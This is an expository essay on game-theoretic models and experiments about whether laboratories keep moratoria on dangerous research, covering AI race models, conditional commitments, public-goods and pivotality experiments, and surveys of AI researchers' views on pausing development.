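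In a group of ten laboratories with thresholds from 0 to 9, the laboratory with threshold 0 goes ahead whatever the others do. Its decision is enough to make the one with threshold 1 go ahead, and those two are enough to bring in the one with threshold 2. This continues until all ten are doing the work.

If the second laboratory's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first laboratory still goes ahead, but the process stops there because every other laboratory is waiting for at least two to have done so. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so the two fields would look almost the same in a survey of attitudes.

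Granovetter imagined newspapers describing one crowd as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, although the crowds were almost identical. An observer could similarly call one field of laboratories reckless and the other responsible. A moratorium that nearly every laboratory keeps is therefore weak evidence that the field has strong scruples, and it may not last. If an eleventh laboratory with threshold 1 enters the seemingly responsible field, all eleven go ahead.

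The model also suggests that persuasion would do the most good early in the sequence. Convincing the second laboratory to wait until one more has started prevents nine of the ten projects, whereas convincing the most reluctant laboratory never to do the work prevents only one. But nobody is likely to know which laboratory is second, and it may not know its own threshold until a rival moves.

All this assumes that laboratories can see what the others are doing and that none withdraws once it has started. When work is secret, laboratories respond to rumours, and a false rumour can set off the same chain. The variation in thresholds also needs an explanation. In Conitzer's game with no added harm, a purely selfish laboratory whose *r* is above 1 has a threshold of exactly 1. Higher thresholds make sense if the work seems less shameful as it becomes more common, or if investors and staff press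 harder as more rivals enter.

### Races to be first

In Conitzer's game, a player chooses whether to go ahead at all. In most race models, everyone is already competing, so restraint means taking more precautions at the risk of coming second.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also differ in "enmity", or how much they mind a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

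Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams generally increases the risk. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, suffers from its shortcuts only if it wins, and with five teams it wins only a fifth of the time. Each shortcut still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams, so the team takes more shortcuts. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters far more than shortcuts. Then only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities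 up to 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

Knowing rivals' progress is dangerous because it reveals close races. A leader who knows that the runner-up is far behind can take full precautions, but one who sees a rival just behind takes fewer to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was always lowest when no team knew anyone's capability. These results depend heavily on enmity. Halving it reduces the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%, and at zero enmity nobody takes risks to win. The results also assume that only the first AI matters, so the losers' carelessness does no harm.

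*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict their own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions, so a more careful player gains no safety from its extra care and is less likely to win. It therefore loosens its restrictions to match. All players end up choosing the same level, which depends on the player who values winning most and not on the number of players.

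Adding rivals makes this common level safer, and two players are the worst case. In one of Polborn's examples, winning is worth a tenth as much to each player as avoiding catastrophe, and a small technical lead greatly improves the odds of winning. The chance of catastrophe is then 42% with two players and 21% with ten. With more rivals, a player who loosens slightly is less likely to win the contest as a result, but still risks its own destruction. The two models give different results because, in the race of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger from a team's own shortcuts shrinks as rivals join.

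Polborn's result seems to fit research better when any project can cause the disaster, whether or not it finishes first. But it holds the most reckless player fixed while others join, and newcomers may be more reckless than anyone already there. If one of the ten players values winning half as much as avoiding catastrophe, the same formula gives a risk of 56%. The result also assumes that players settle on the safest stable outcome, although complete recklessness is always stable too.

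Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks why even an enormous danger might not slow a race. Two countries are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*, and otherwise both countries suffer ruin *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

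leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Suppose *π* is 1/2 and *I* is 1. Leading beats following whenever the prize is above 2, however bad the ruin. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is above 2 + *D*. With *D* = 10, any prize between 2 and 12 makes a country deploy even though it expects to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as *D* grows.

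Worry about safety can even speed up deployment. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. With *D* = 10, getting there first is worth an extra 10 × 0.1 = 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even with no prize. This "saviour premium" grows as the country's fear of ruin grows, so the most worried may move first if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan believes the heads of several AI companies have reasoned this way. Both sides can believe that their own AI is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong.

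The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one country waits, its rival will deploy, so the model has no outcome in which neither does. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way. In Conitzer's terms, it is the stag hunt after the other player has gone ahead, when joining gains 1 whatever *r* is. While both players are still holding back, however, a larger shared harm makes restraint easier to sustain. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but a pause that both sides keep would produce the outcome the model leaves out.

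### Whether AI development has to be a race

In some models, the players make their decision before the race begins. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. Both tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI, so neither country can choose a future without it.

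*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives each side the option of not building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. A side that builds alone either wins or causes a doom that both sides share. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is low and a stag hunt when it is above a certain threshold. That threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

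Fear of losing the race does not affect this crossover, because a side can't lose to a rival that isn't building. But it raises how much a side must trust its rival before pausing. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the post's payoffs imply that a side should pause when it thinks the chance that its rival is building is below 56%. If losing is five times as bad, that limit falls to 29%.

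One reader objected that leaders may value winning far more than the post assumes, since superintelligence might save them from ageing and death. The post's author replied that most government decision-makers do not consider life extension, although heads of AI companies might. The author also conceded that the game would change if the losing side's AI could cause doom too. Holding back could then be the best choice whatever the rival did, much as in Conitzer's game when large harms add up.

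Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar argument against an American race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on the same assumptions, a race would raise the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better strategy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the contest could create conditions for cooperation.

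Whether AI development is a race that nobody can leave depends partly on what the players believe about the danger, and they may disagree. A company that thinks the chance of doom is 0.1% may want to build regardless of what its rivals do, while one that puts it at 20% would gladly stop if the others stopped. But the more worried company can foresee that the optimistic one will build, and if extra projects add little risk, it has a selfish reason to build too. The most optimistic company can therefore decide for the whole industry, even though most of the others are in a stag hunt and would prefer to hold back if everyone did.

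### Conditional commitments and verification

A player in a stag hunt wants to hold back but fears being the only one. A conditional commitment deals with this fear because it binds only if the others make the same promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats commitments as a way to overcome the incentive to go back on an agreement to cooperate, and distinguishes conditional from unconditional ones.

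In Conitzer's stag hunt with *r* = 3/2, signing a conditional promise to hold back can't leave a player worse off. If the rival signs too, both get 0, the best outcome either can reach. If the rival refuses, the promise lapses and the player is free to go ahead, whereas an unconditional promise would leave the player holding back alone, with a payoff of −3/2. Once both have signed and believe each other, neither has a reason to cheat, since going ahead would lower its payoff from 0 to −1/2.

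Both players would also sign in the prisoner's dilemma with *r* = 3/4, because 0 is better than −1/2. But after signing, each can get 1/4 by breaking the promise, even when certain that the other will keep it. The promise therefore holds only if somebody can impose a penalty greater than 1/4 for breaking it.

Repetition can sometimes replace an outside enforcer. If the two players face the same choice every year and each would respond to a breach by going ahead in every later year, cheating gains 1/4 once and loses 1/2 every year after that. Keeping the promise is then better for anyone who values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) writes that such arrangements require patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe. Publishing a dangerous method does not meet the repetition requirement, because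 it cannot be undone and a second publication matters much less.

With many laboratories, the promise also has to specify how many must sign. If one project does as much harm as several, a single holdout leaves the danger in place, so the promise should bind only when every laboratory has signed. That is hard to achieve, because even if each of twenty laboratories is 95% likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all of them sign is only 36%.

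Where harms add up, a smaller group can benefit from its own restraint. If *r* is 1/4 and a group of five holds back, each member gives up a gain of 1 but avoids harm of 5/4, even if the other fifteen carry on. The promise could therefore take effect with five signatures. Each member would still do better by breaking the promise while the other four kept it, so this smaller agreement needs penalties too.

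Verification plays a different part in each game. In the stag hunt, it can give a player enough trust in its rival to hold back. Suppose a player with *r* = 3/2 thinks there is an even chance that its rival is secretly going ahead. That is above the limit of one third, so the player goes ahead as well. Now suppose inspectors visit the rival. They would detect a secret project 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a secret project falls to 17%, and the player does better to hold back, even if there is no penalty for secret projects.

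In the prisoner's dilemma, a player still gains by cheating after an inspection confirms that the rival is holding back. Inspections help by making penalties possible. If inspectors catch 80% of breaches, a fine has to exceed about 0.31 to outweigh the gain of 0.25 from cheating.

Verification can also bring back the problem of rivals knowing each other's progress. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early stages of a race, because a country that knows its rival is years away can take its time. But near the end, a country that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan proposes sharing the prize, since neither country would gain by going first if the second were sure of half. Limiting what inspectors report might also help. To keep a moratorium, laboratories need to know whether a rival is doing the forbidden work, and inspectors can often tell them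 this without revealing how good the rival would be at it.

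## Experiments: what a selfish minority does to a cooperative majority

The players in race models act in their own interest. When experimenters put real people in similar positions and pay them according to their choices, most give up some money to benefit others. A minority does not, and the damage this minority causes depends heavily on the rules of the game.

### A shared pool and a vote

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which selfish players harm later players, who cannot retaliate. According to the economics site Evonomics, the players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units, from which each takes between 0 and 20. If together they take 50 or fewer, the pool refills for another five people. If they take more, it does not refill, and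 every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another follows. A fair share of the 50-unit limit is 10 units, but a player who cares only about money takes 20, because the loss falls entirely on later generations.

Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools and let everyone decide individually. Most players (68%) took 10 units or fewer. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation had refilled. Two were left by the third generation and none by the fourth.

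A two-thirds majority achieves so little because one person can undo the restraint of four. If four players take 10 units and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. When 68% of people cooperate, only about 15% of random groups of five are made up entirely of cooperators. Slightly more pools than that survived, probably because some players took less than their share and offset a greedier player.

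In a second version, each of the five players voted by proposing an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools now lasted until their games ended. Three cooperators were enough to decide the vote. The vote also reassured people who were willing to hold back but did not want to be the only ones, and the share of cooperators rose to 88%.

Both effects mattered. With the original 68% cooperating, a group of five would have about an 81% chance of containing the necessary three cooperators, so a pool would have roughly a 35% chance of lasting five generations. With 88%, those chances would rise to 99% and 93%. Voting also remained fairly effective under harsher conditions. Cutting the chance of a further generation by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of saving a pool by 4.6 points, and cutting the permitted total by 10 units lowered it by 14.6 points.

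The third version most resembles a moratorium with holdouts. Three of the five players voted and had to follow the result, while the other two did not learn it and took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the recorded decisions to simulate 10,000 pools over 15 generations. Under the partial vote, 1.5% of the pools survived, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

The partial vote, which bound three people out of five, still delayed the loss of the pool. The figure of 1.5% after 15 generations implies that about three groups in four saved the pool each time, compared with fewer than one in four when everyone decided alone. A moratorium that covers only its supporters may also delay harm, although researchers have one disadvantage. The three voters could offset one outsider who took 20 units by taking about 6 each, but a laboratory cannot offset somebody else's dangerous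 publication by publishing even less itself.

Hauser and colleagues liken the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol. In data from 128 countries, they also find that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies, but many other differences between countries could explain this. The experiment is better evidence, though its main weakness as a guide to research is that the software enforced the result of the vote, so nobody could refuse it or leave the group. The players also knew exactly how much they could take before the pool collapsed, and no one knows the equivalent limit for a dangerous line of research.

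### People who cooperate if others do

The players whom the vote reassured are conditional cooperators, people who contribute if they expect others to. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured how common they are and what happens to them over time. In Zurich, 140 students from subjects other than economics played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, or 1.6 in total. The contributor lost 0.6 tokens on each one, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

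In one part of the experiment, the students filled in a table saying how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. Some of the answers counted for real payments, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. Just over half (55%) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 23% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and the remaining 10% fitted no pattern. The tables measure something similar to Granovetter's thresholds, but with amounts instead of a yes or no.

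In the other part, the students played ten rounds, in a new group each time, and guessed beforehand what the others would give. Average contributions started at about eight tokens and fell in all six sessions, by roughly 0.64 tokens a round.

Conditional cooperators who meet free riders expect less next time and give less themselves. But Fischbacher and Gächter found that contributions would decline even without free riders, because most conditional cooperators only partly match what others give. On average, a student was willing to give about 1 token plus 0.425 tokens for every token the others gave. If everyone follows that rule and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, an average of 8 tokens falls to 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1. The real decline was slower because the students changed their expectations only gradually. In a simulation where everyone matched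 the others fully, contributions stayed at 8.

The average rule includes the free riders' zeros, so it does not quite describe a group without them. Dividing both numbers in the rule by 0.77, the share of students who were not free riders, roughly corrects for this. Contributions then settle at about 2.8 tokens, compared with 1.7 with free riders included. Free riders make the fall larger, but most of it happens without them.

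A moratorium could weaken in this way even if no laboratory openly breaks it. If every laboratory interprets the agreed limits slightly more loosely than it thinks the others do, the limits will loosen each year. It would then be a mistake to focus only on catching a few offenders. Precise limits might do more to prevent this loosening because they leave less room for generous interpretation.

The game best matches research where accident risks add up, because each refusal then helps a little, as each token did. It is a poorer match for research that could yield a dangerous method, because a group that gave little in one round could give more in the next, while a field cannot recover this way once someone publishes the method. The students also played anonymously with changing partners, so they could not build a reputation or punish anyone. Laboratories in a small field usually know who is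 doing what, which may slow the decline in cooperation.

### The argument that someone else will do it

The replacement argument is that refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the work. This is a claim about consequences, and it can be true. But it settles the matter only if the replacement is practically certain and would do the same work about as soon and at least as carefully, and if the extra project adds no danger of its own.

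People often treat a likely replacement as a certain one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that another laboratory will publish the same method within a year, and a 10% chance that nobody ever will. If publication would cause 1,000 deaths on average, refusing would still prevent 100 on average, plus any prevented by the delay. Few private gains from a paper would justify those deaths.

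The argument that others will go ahead anyway can also be self-fulfilling, as in a stag hunt where every laboratory goes ahead because it expects the others to. Researchers who sincerely regret this should welcome a commitment to hold back if the others do. If they reject one that they expect the others to keep, they were probably using the argument as an excuse to pursue the prize.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when the argument is available. The figures that follow come from an earlier working paper by Falk and Szech (2017), which also gives a formula for the choice. Let *u* be the value of the money to the person, *c* the moral weight they give to causing the harm, and *p* the chance that they are pivotal, meaning that their own choice decides the outcome. The person takes the money if *u* is greater than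 *pc*, so even someone with strong scruples may take it when *p* is small.

The first experiment took place in Bonn with 252 people, mostly students. In one condition, each person decided alone whether to receive €10 and have a healthy mouse killed, or to receive nothing and let it live. In the other condition, people decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one took the €10, all eight of the group's mice died. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

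Of those deciding alone, 46.0% chose to have the mouse killed. In groups, 58.6% did, although a pivotal person's choice would kill eight mice instead of one. People who thought they were more likely to be pivotal were less willing to kill. Of the seventeen people who guessed that nobody else in their group would take the money, only one took it.

Every mouse in the group condition died, and the rule alone would have been enough to cause this. If people in groups had behaved like those deciding alone, at least one member of a group of eight would still have taken the money more than 99% of the time. The excuse led more people to take part in the killing but hardly changed how many mice died.

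The replacement argument was also nearly correct in this experiment. Given how people behaved, the chance that the other seven would all refuse was about 0.2%. Half the participants estimated this chance at 10% or more, so they overestimated their influence.

Falk and Szech found the same pattern with 481 people who could keep €10 or send €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the group conditions, if one of the eight members kept the money, none of the group's donations were made. The participants then unexpectedly faced the same choice again.

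| How people decided | People | Kept the money, first round | Change in second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 121 | 39.7% | Less than 1 point higher |
| In groups of eight, all at once | 120 | 58.3% | 12.5 points higher |
| In groups of eight, one after another | 240 | 72.1% | 14.2 points higher |

Before the second round, people in groups learned whether someone had destroyed the donation, and many stopped believing that their own choice mattered. When people decided in turn, those who went first behaved about as well as people deciding alone. But once one person kept the money, almost everyone who decided later did too. They no longer had a donation to protect, just as a laboratory no longer has a secret to protect once a rival has published it. Only 2 of the 30 groups that decided in turn made their donation in the first round, and none of the groups that decided all at once did.

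People might claim to expect the worst of others to justify taking the money. To check this, Falk and Szech paid 87 people who had no part in the charity decisions to predict them. Their predictions were very similar to the participants' expectations, so the participants' pessimism was probably sincere. In the mouse experiment, about 18% of those who thought they had no chance of being pivotal still turned down the money. These people seem to treat the act as wrong in itself, so the replacement argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

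A clear norm might make people less willing to excuse a selfish act on the grounds that someone else could do it instead. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied whether people use this excuse. In the 2017 working-paper version, they reported that participants did not use it when a social norm classified the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly when no norm existed. The published article claims only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Such norms are least likely to exist for new technologies, so if this is right, a field would do well to settle what counts as unacceptable before anyone is able to do it.

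Related work shows how easily the cause can be misread. An influential 2013 study by Falk and Szech seemed to show that trading in a market erodes people's morals. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found the same main effect, but used additional treatments to trace it to repeated play, with or without a market. That criticism applies less to the experiments on being pivotal, because people there were already more selfish in groups in the first round, and repetition barely changed the behaviour of those deciding alone.

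More recently, Holzmann's doctoral dissertation (2026) described an experiment in which actual replacements increased total harm to others. Beliefs about being replaced did not seem to cause the increase. This fits the arithmetic of the mouse experiment, where the harm depended much more on whether anybody would step in than on how many people excused themselves.

### A race between two imaginary companies

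These players gained nothing by being first. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, raced against each other in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

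Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Winners and tied players, but not losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

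The table below gives the average points a player stood to gain by making the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the other player does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60%, players who stick to one choice are in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other's choice. At 90%, Unsafe gains almost nothing even against an Unsafe opponent.

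Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to gamble to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither hypothesis. The main regressions cover 2,888 choices, from the second round onwards, made by 338 of the 471 people recruited. These participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Their willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice among six bets, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

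At a maximum risk of 10%, the share of Unsafe choices was higher, at 64%. The researchers added this treatment after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and about 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. After the regressions adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the treatments were no longer statistically significant, so it is uncertain how much the size of the risk affected people's choices.

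The more interesting results came from exploratory analysis, a search for patterns that were not predicted in advance. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one of the simpler regressions, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

This looks like the conditional cooperation of the Zurich students, now in a race, but part of it may have arisen because some pairs contained two people inclined towards Unsafe. When Fernández Domingos and Han used a model that gives each pair its own starting tendency, the corresponding estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. They say the results do not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

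The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this effect only just reached significance (*p* = 0.048). Without adjusting for each player's first-round choice, it was not significant. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, so players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe again. The idea is plausible but needs testing in a new preregistered experiment.

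The risk in this game was also private, since a setback could lose a reckless winner a few pounds but hurt no one else. In dangerous research, most of the harm falls on other people. A selfish researcher therefore has less reason to be careful than the participants had, while one with scruples has more, and the experiment does not show which difference would matter more. It does show that many people will take a serious risk with their own money when a rival might get ahead. Over half the choices were Unsafe even in the treatment where a winner who consistently chose Unsafe would almost certainly have lost everything.

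### From players to laboratories

The percentages in these experiments should not be applied to laboratories. The Zurich students earned about 35 Swiss francs for 90 minutes, and the race paid at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. A laboratory may have years of work at stake, and a company billions of dollars. The potential harm is also greater, so it is hard to say whether higher stakes would make people more selfish or more careful. Students and online workers also lack scientists' training and professional reputation. Lewis and colleagues recruited professionals for their experiments on the unilateralist's curse, but the decisions were hypothetical.

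Who takes part may matter more than the money at stake. Experimenters assign recruits to groups, so the share of selfish people in the groups is about the same as among the recruits. In a research field, people choose whether to enter. If a moratorium leaves a valuable prize unclaimed, the prize may attract the people who care least about the danger. Even a field in which nearly everyone is scrupulous could then include someone who breaks the moratorium. But if only three or four laboratories can do the work, one of them is less likely to be selfish.

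Organisations also make decisions differently from individuals. A research director who would refuse to have a mouse killed for €10 may still answer to a board or an investor. Colleagues can also object to a bad decision before anyone acts on it, a check that none of these players faced.

The result that carries over best is the effect of changing a rule while the people and the stakes stay much the same. Groups of similar players sharing the same pool almost always exhausted it when they decided individually, but almost always sustained it when they voted. In the charity experiment, many more people chose the same €10 when one selfish choice was enough to cancel everyone's donation. Both differences are large, and neither depends on the exact share of selfish people.

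In these experiments, players could harm others only when they were not competing to be first, so the combination that matters most for dangerous research remains untested. When players did compete, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. An experiment in which a reckless winner's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, or a donation to charity, would be closer to the choice a laboratory faces and would cost little more to run than the existing race.

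## Surveys and open letters: what researchers say they would hold back from

Surveys include scientists who were missing from most of the experiments, but respondents don't have to act on their answers. A researcher can support a moratorium in a questionnaire and still continue work that it would stop. Surveys and open letters are therefore better evidence of what people in a field believe than of what they would give up.

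### What a stated opinion can show

In December 2024 AI Impacts sent its fourth survey to 19,874 researchers who had published in leading AI venues the year before. About 10% replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now publish less, so their staff were probably under-represented. Of those who replied, 51% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the share among all those invited would be about 34%.

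A self-selected audience can differ far more. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer to a nearly identical question was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The researchers' median was 5% in the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Small changes in wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference.

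Wording can greatly affect survey answers. In the 2024 survey, the median year by which respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds much the same, the year was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the two dates were more than 69 years apart in the 2023 round. Answers about a "halt", a "pause" and a "slowdown" may be just as sensitive to wording.

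The signatures on an open letter don't show how much of a field agrees with it, because those who didn't sign include opponents, people who feared their employer and people who never saw the letter. A thousand signatures could come from most of a field or a small fraction of it.

Even in a perfect survey, endorsing a halt for everyone would not show that respondents would stop their own work. In both Conitzer's prisoner's dilemma and his stag hunt, every player prefers everyone holding back to everyone going ahead, so even players who would break a moratorium could sincerely support it. It would be more informative to ask respondents how many others must stop before they would, much as the students in Zurich filled in tables of what they would contribute. A selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma would answer that no number is enough.

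### Fifteen researchers on their colleagues

In *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) asked researchers at greater length about catastrophic risk and who should govern it. They conducted fifteen interviews of 30 to 80 minutes, about half with people in AI and half with people in biotechnology. They started with their own and colleagues' contacts, asked for further names, then sought people to fill gaps in seniority, field and location. More than a third of the interviewees were at the top of their field, and four fifths worked in the United States. A sample this small and selected this way can illustrate how researchers reason but can't establish how common that reasoning is.

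Many interviewees preferred building things to thinking about policy, which one senior AI researcher found "boring and distressing". Nathan and Hyams call this the engineering mindset. They trace it to curiosity, which gets quicker feedback from technical work than from politics. Oppenheimer described a similar attitude in his remark about technically sweet problems, although some interviewees knew they had this attitude and accepted that somebody should think about the consequences.

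When discussing what does restrain scientists, interviewees talked mainly about money and careers. One said that researchers follow the rules because they would otherwise lose their funding. Others noted that technical work pays best, which draws people away from policy even when they care about it. Interviewees brought up moral persuasion less readily. A biologist who had helped set up voluntary safeguards among companies that make DNA to order said he was not trying to convince anybody and instead looked for arrangements that also served the companies' interests.

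That voluntary consortium covers only about 80% of orders, so it has holdouts too. Another interviewee doubted that journals could do much better at limiting publication, because editors would disagree about which findings were hazardous and authors could take their papers to journals with less cautious editors. This is the unilateralist's curse among editors, since the most optimistic one would decide whether a paper was published.

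Interviewees often worried most about a neighbouring field. One, used to the safety norms of DNA synthesis, was amazed that protein design had none. Nathan and Hyams suggest that people with early control over a technology tend to ignore their influence, while those who worry about the technology work in neighbouring fields and have little influence over it. If that pattern is common, a survey could find widespread concern among scientists but almost none among the few able to do the dangerous work.

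### A poll on mirror life

On 3 October 2025, Arizona State University hosted a workshop in Washington on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. In *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel report live polls of about 125 participants, a third of them in the room and the rest online. The participants included life scientists, biosafety officers, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff.

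The organisers asked how risky it would be to create mirror life. The largest group (36%) did not know, while 34% thought it very or extremely risky, 27% moderately risky and 3% slightly risky. Nobody chose "not risky at all". They also asked whether research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms should be prohibited at this stage; 27% said yes, 31% said no and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

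Gillum and colleagues nevertheless list among the workshop's points of consensus that efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not proceed. The discussion may have changed people's minds, or some participants may have thought that nobody should do the work but that a formal ban was premature. The organisers may also have heard more agreement than there was. The poll does not show a majority for prohibition, and many of those voting had jobs overseeing or studying research, such as biosafety officers, who would give up much less under a ban than a chemist who has spent ten years on mirror molecules.

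### AI researchers on slowing down

Most AI researchers agree that the danger deserves attention, but they are much less united on what to give up. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 in which 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. But 82% wanted the public to control any AGI that private companies develop.

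That 70% is hard to interpret. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, apparently about the same survey, describes a majority who either do not support a halt or think one would be unenforceable. Someone who would stop if others did, but doubts that they would, is therefore counted with someone who sees no danger. The 475 respondents were also mostly academics (67%), with 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

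More recent answers lean further towards caution. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, and nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Almost two thirds thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random, a sample this small would give the 40% figure a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may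 be the same survey, with those who wanted a stop added to those who wanted a slowdown, so it is safer not to count it as a second result.

In one survey, 70% of researchers opposed a pause, and in another, less than two years later, a majority favored restraint. Researchers may have changed their minds, given what happened in those years, but the samples and questions were different. A pause in research might affect most academics' own projects, whereas slowing the most advanced systems would not.

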